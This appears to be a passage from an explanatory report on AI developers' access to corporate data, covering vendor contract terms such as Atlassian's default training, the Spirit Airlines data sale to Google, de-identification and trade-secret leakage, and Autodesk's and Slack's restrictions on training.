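A promise in a contract protects customers more than one on a support page, but the vendor may still be able to change it. Atlassian may change its current agreement by posting a new version on its website, and must make reasonable efforts to do so 30 days ahead (Atlassian, 2026, section 20.9). For paid plans, a change normally applies from the next order or renewal. Atlassian can apply it sooner if the law requires it or if the change reflects new or updated features. A customer that objects to an early change then has 30 days to cancel and get a refund for the unused period, but has no other remedy. A small firm that misses the notice is bound by the new terms.

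Customers can also find it hard to tell from the contract what has changed. Section 4.1 of Atlassian's agreement describes what the company may do with customer data only by referring to a separate data processing addendum. In *Atlassian Enables Default Customer Data Collection to Train AI*, a post on Atlassian's own forum, Jason M_ (2026) complained that the addendum let the company "provide and improve" its products but did not explicitly mention AI training. Lawyers warn about the same ambiguity in older contracts.

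If Atlassian broke a promise about training, the customer could sue but probably wouldn't recover much. Section 14 excludes lost profits and caps most claims at what the customer paid for the product in the previous twelve months. Some breaches of confidentiality are exempt from the cap, but claims about customer data are not. If the design studio pays $3,000 a year, it could recover about $3,000 at most, even if the leaked design was worth far more. It could also ask a court to order Atlassian to stop, which might be more useful. Either claim would require evidence of what Atlassian had trained on, which customers can't inspect.

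Regulators can investigate without a customer proving anything first. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidance warning about quiet, retroactive changes to terms. The guidance created no new rule but relied on a long-standing ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which would still apply if the FTC withdrew the guidance. The agency acted on the same principle in 2004, when it settled with Gateway Learning, an education company that had changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held.

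Atlassian's change would be hard to challenge. The company announced it four months ahead and gave administrators about 90 days with the finished settings, so it was hardly secret. Most of Atlassian's customers are also organisations rather than consumers. The change is retroactive in the sense that it seems to include years of old pages, since the FAQs do not limit it to material created after August 17.

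Courts have said less so far. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in California against Figma, which makes design software, accusing it of enrolling customers in AI training without proper permission. Figma denies this and says it does not train on customers' data without their authorisation. Such a case could matter to people outside it, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records of its training data.

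Customers can also leave, or threaten to. HubSpot gave way in four days, while Atlassian went ahead despite complaints. The companies' financial positions may help explain the difference. The Information notes that HubSpot's shares had fallen 75% since early 2025 on fears that AI would hurt its business, which left it poorly placed to lose customers. Atlassian was in a stronger position by August. Eleven days before its change took effect, SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian stock skyrockets more than 30% as cloud growth roars back* (2026) reported that Atlassian's shares had risen on news of faster cloud growth.

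But the two companies also asked for different things. HubSpot wanted to give recognisable contacts to other businesses, possibly competitors, and any sales manager could see the harm in that. Atlassian wanted to learn from data with the names removed. Customers who disliked this could at least keep their pages out of it, and they had months to get used to the idea. Two cases with this many differences can't show how much the threat of leaving mattered. Atlassian's share price doesn't show that customers approved, either. The growth behind it came before the change took effect, and any departures would show up much later, because moving years of tasks and pages to another product takes a long time.

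HubSpot's reversal shows that customers can stop a change quickly when they understand it and object together. HubSpot dropped the pooling of contacts after customers objected. Model training, which is covered by an older clause that few seem to have objected to, is still on by default.

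## What do these promises mean for AI developers who want corporate data?

A vendor that promises not to train on customer content gives up building shared models from that content, though the extent depends on the wording. Zoom's promise covers every kind of AI model, while Slack's and Adobe's cover only generative ones. Some vendors, including Zoom and Atlassian, also rule out training by outside AI companies.

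These promises leave many uses of corporate data open. Suppose the meeting service that recorded the equipment maker's sales call has promised never to train a shared generative model on calls. It may still study usage data, such as which summaries people open. It may also derive numbers from the transcripts, as Atlassian does for its metadata, and use them to train a shared predictive model that ranks search results. It may pass transcripts to a language model through retrieval, or train a separate model for the equipment maker alone. The equipment maker can also give its recordings to another AI developer, within the limits of privacy law and its own confidentiality agreements, because the vendor's promise doesn't bind the customer.

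Most of this is of little use to a developer who wants to train a general AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with ordinary office software. Click counts can improve a search box, but they contain almost nothing about how a sales team prepares a quotation. Retrieval doesn't change the model, and a model trained for one customer is normally available only to that customer. The developer's remaining sources are vendors that never made such a promise, work that employees paste into personal chatbot accounts, and companies that agree to share or sell their records.

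### Whose data ends up in the pool

Vendors that train by default don't get a representative sample of their customers. Atlassian takes page text by default only from its two cheaper plans, and it excludes government bodies and some regulated customers altogether. Smaller companies tend to buy cheaper plans, so the text probably comes mostly from small firms in lightly regulated industries.

Defaults that differ by customer size can greatly change the training data. If a vendor has 80 customers with 20 employees each and 20 customers with 2,000 employees each, and every employee writes the same amount, the large firms produce 96% of the text. If the small firms contribute by default and the large ones don't, the pool excludes all of that text. If one large firm then opts in, it supplies 56% of the pool, and the model learns that firm's habits more than any other firm's.

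The missing firms matter when training an agent because they work differently from the firms in the pool. A manager at a ten-person studio might approve an invoice by replying "fine by me". At a bank, the same payment might need a second signature, a sanctions check and a record for the auditors. An agent trained on the studio's messages could skip those steps, and nothing in its training data would show that they were missing. A vendor can give extra weight to the few large firms it has, but that won't teach the agent procedures that appear nowhere in the pool.

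The skew is smaller for other kinds of data. Atlassian collects metadata from most large customers too, so a search model trained on metadata should reflect their habits better. Some large firms also use cheap plans, and the default settings alone don't show how many customers have changed them.

### Buying records from the companies that made them

Developers can avoid the vendors by buying archives directly, mostly from companies that have closed. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Keelan Miskell, who wound down a crypto startup, got roughly $25,000 for its code. He expected perhaps $15,000 more for the data the startup kept in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack. The broker, SimpleClosure, helps startups shut down. Its data sales platform has handled more than 150 deals, and 47% of the company's deals now include code or data.

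Buyers often want the archives for what Gizmodo calls "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks. A developer might recreate a firm's inbox and shared files as they stood one morning, ask an agent to deal with a client's complaint, and grade its work against what the staff did. Nick Heiner, who leads this work at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one firm's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined, if its conversations are varied and deep enough.

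The largest known sale is of business data from Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction for the data in August with a bid of $10 million. The archive holds an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). Counting only these emails and messages, Google paid less than two cents for each.

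George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) notes that the package offered for sale also included about 30 million lines of code and more than 175,000 employee records, but not Spirit's 97.5 million passenger profiles or its loyalty scheme records. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) also lists financial databases, audits and presentations.

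Google told Axios that the data could help in "improving our products and AI models". Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* suggests that the data could provide examples of how work moves through a large company. A cancelled flight might leave traces in the maintenance log, the crew schedulers' chat and the refund records. Google could use those traces to train or test an agent that works out what happened from several systems, but only if the records still match up after the names are removed.

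The flight attendants' union objected to this matching. The sale agreement required de-identification to preserve "referential integrity across the data set", according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. This could mean that one employee appears under the same code throughout the data. If employee 4471 works at a small base, took leave in March and once complained about a particular captain, a former colleague could probably work out who that is. The union also argued that the deal's privacy protections didn't adequately cover sensitive information (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*).

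Members of Congress made a similar case in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Hoyle (2026). They pointed out that workers have fewer privacy protections than consumers, even though Spirit had collected far more private information about its workers than about its customers. They also asked Google and Spirit to leave out reports from voluntary safety programmes. Airlines depend on pilots and other staff to report fatigue and mistakes, and employees may report less if they think an AI company could later obtain the reports.

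In September Micro1, a startup that supplies training data, offered $12.5 million and extra privacy promises. The court's privacy ombudsman said she would need more time to investigate Micro1 if the court considered it as a buyer (Shao, 2026, *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*).

Google kept the deal but accepted tighter terms. The revised agreement excludes medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor must review the de-identified data, and Google may not try to identify anyone in it. The flight attendants' union then withdrew its objection, provided the court's order matched these terms. Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions withdrew theirs too. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17, 2026.

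Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy startup Cloaked, told Smalley that the sale still puts employees at risk because copies spread and someone eventually connects the data points. The ban on re-identification applies to Google but wouldn't stop someone who stole the data. The independent review therefore matters more, since it happens before Google receives anything.

The exclusions also reduce what a model can learn. Spirit was a large company in a heavily regulated industry, so its data might have filled part of the gap left by software vendors' defaults. But Google won't get its safety and disciplinary records, which would show how such a company handles mistakes.

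A no-training promise from a software vendor would not have stopped Spirit from selling the chats. They came from Microsoft Teams, but a promise by Microsoft about its own training would not have covered a sale by Spirit.

### Know-how survives when the names are gone

The safeguards in the Spirit deal mostly protect people. A bankrupt airline has few business methods left to keep from its rivals, but a working company has many. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, gives the example of a manufacturer that lets an AI vendor use twenty years of equipment-failure records. The vendor removes names, customer identifiers and serial numbers before using the records to improve its system. With invented details, one record might look like this:

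| Field | Original | After de-identification |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Dana Ruiz | Removed |
| Serial number | 88213 | Removed |
| Vibration, previous three weeks | Up 20% | Up 20% |
| Temperature, previous three weeks | Up 6°C | Up 6°C |
| Days since last greasing | 70 | 70 |
| Result | Bearing failed | Bearing failed |

One such record is of little use to a competitor. But a model trained on thousands of them, along with records of machines that kept running, can learn which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to come three weeks before a failure. The manufacturer may have spent years finding that pattern. If the vendor builds it into a shared product, a rival gets the same early warning without seeing any of the records. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak".

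The vendor could also delete the measurements, but then the model would have nothing to learn about failures. De-identification can't solve this problem because the manufacturer's secret is what makes the records useful for training. De-identification works better when the model learns something common to all companies. For example, a model that ranks messages can learn that people prefer to read messages from colleagues they know, and no company loses an advantage as a result.

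Trade-secret law offers only partial protection. It generally covers valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A manufacturer that agreed to a broad training clause would struggle to argue that the vendor took the knowledge improperly. It would also have to show that its own records, not someone else's, had improved a rival's warnings. Venable recommends more specific de-identification requirements in the contract, which can reduce some of the risk. A clause based on Brown's argument would limit what the vendor's system may learn as well as who may hold the data.

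### Vendors that keep data from other developers

Some vendors' terms restrict AI training by everyone else, including the customers who made the data. Autodesk makes Revit and other design software for architects and engineers. Day's *Rewriting the rules* describes a clause in Autodesk's terms that, taken literally, barred customers from training their own AI models on anything they produced with its software. The clause dated from May 2018, but few customers paid attention to it until late 2025. Several firms then paused or narrowed internal AI projects, such as tools that predicted costs from past buildings, while their lawyers studied the wording.

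Autodesk said it had only meant to stop people from reverse-engineering its products or building competing ones, and it revised the terms on December 8, 2025. Customers may now train models on their own data, provided they don't use Autodesk's products to copy or recreate what the software does. The ban on scraping now covers Autodesk's own and licensed content, not customers' designs.

This helps an architecture firm that wants a private cost-prediction tool more than it helps an AI developer who wants to buy the firm's drawings. Day points out that nobody knows whether a model that automates a manual task in Revit "replicates" Revit. Researchers also told him that models trained on synthetic building designs eventually learn the logic of the tool that made the designs. A developer who trained a design agent on thousands of Revit files and then sold it might therefore face a dispute with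 Autodesk, even if every architect had agreed.

Slack instead restricted other software companies. Its *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) announced tighter limits on how third-party apps could "store, use, and share data" obtained through its APIs, which let other programs read Slack. The limits applied to new apps immediately and to existing ones from June 30, 2025. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) lists three prohibited practices: exporting data in bulk, keeping lasting copies or indexes, and using the data in large language models.

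Glean, whose search tool covers many of a company's applications, had relied on such an index. Cyprus Mail (2025) reports that Glean told customers the change would hamper "your ability to use your data". Without a lasting copy, an outside search tool has to query Slack for each question and work with whatever Slack returns. Salesforce, Slack's owner, said that AI raised important questions about how companies handle customer data. The concern is reasonable, since every extra copy of a message can leak. But Slack also sells its own AI search, and the new terms make competing products worse.

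The limits apply mainly to software companies, not to customers. In October, Slack (2025) clarified that the relevant section applies only to third parties, because customers may now use the same data access channel themselves. Miskell's sale, which included Slack data, suggests that a customer can still export and sell its messages. An AI developer who can't collect Slack messages through an app may still be able to buy them from the customer.

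### Will corporate data become a major source?

Those who expect AI developers to train on more corporate data can point to supply, demand and price. Companies hold huge numbers of records that have never been on the public web, and vendors such as Atlassian and HubSpot already train on some of them by default. MIT Technology Review describes AI labs as reaching the limits of public and synthetic data, and agents need examples of real work, including its interruptions and unfinished threads. The market is also growing quickly. Micro1 told the bankruptcy court that it had completed more than 50 data transactions in 45 days. A company like Google can easily afford two cents a message.

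Developers may also need little corporate data. If they use it mainly to build practice tasks, archives from a few hundred varied companies could influence how agents work far more than their share of the training data would suggest.

But nearly all the known sellers have gone out of business. They no longer have customers to upset or methods to protect, and their creditors or founders want the money. A healthy company would risk much more for a similar price. Miskell's $40,000 may appeal to the founder of a closed startup, but it would hardly persuade a manufacturer to give up twenty years of failure records. Large companies also have the strongest contracts, and HubSpot's case showed that a vendor may have to back down quickly once customers understand what it wants to share. Customers have even less reason to allow training when retrieval can use their data without it.

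Privacy law also limits what data developers can buy. SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok models, but Constantin (2026) notes in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that a defunct company in Europe can't sell data it never had a right to.

Records from failed companies may also be poor training data. Futurism's *Whale Fall* asks whether an AI that is meant to succeed in business should learn from firms that failed. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a bankrupt airline still scheduled crews and paid invoices competently most days, and a developer can grade an agent against better decisions than the staff made. But a closed startup's archive may cover only a few years and a handful of people, so an AI can't learn from it how a large organisation coordinates its work.

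The public figures cover deals and prices, but not the share of any model's training data that comes from companies, so they don't settle the argument. The price data is also incomplete, and Shao found no reliable market average. More importantly, no company has released tests comparing training on real work data with the alternatives, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*. Developers can also pay specialists to write realistic tasks, which avoids most of the privacy and trade-secret problems. If those tasks work nearly as well, developers have little reason to fight over company archives.

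For now, corporate archives seem more likely to matter as a source of practice tasks for AI models than as bulk training text. Companies that have shut down can supply enough data for practice tasks. Bulk training would require data from large, healthy companies, which would want either far more money or a model that their competitors can't use.
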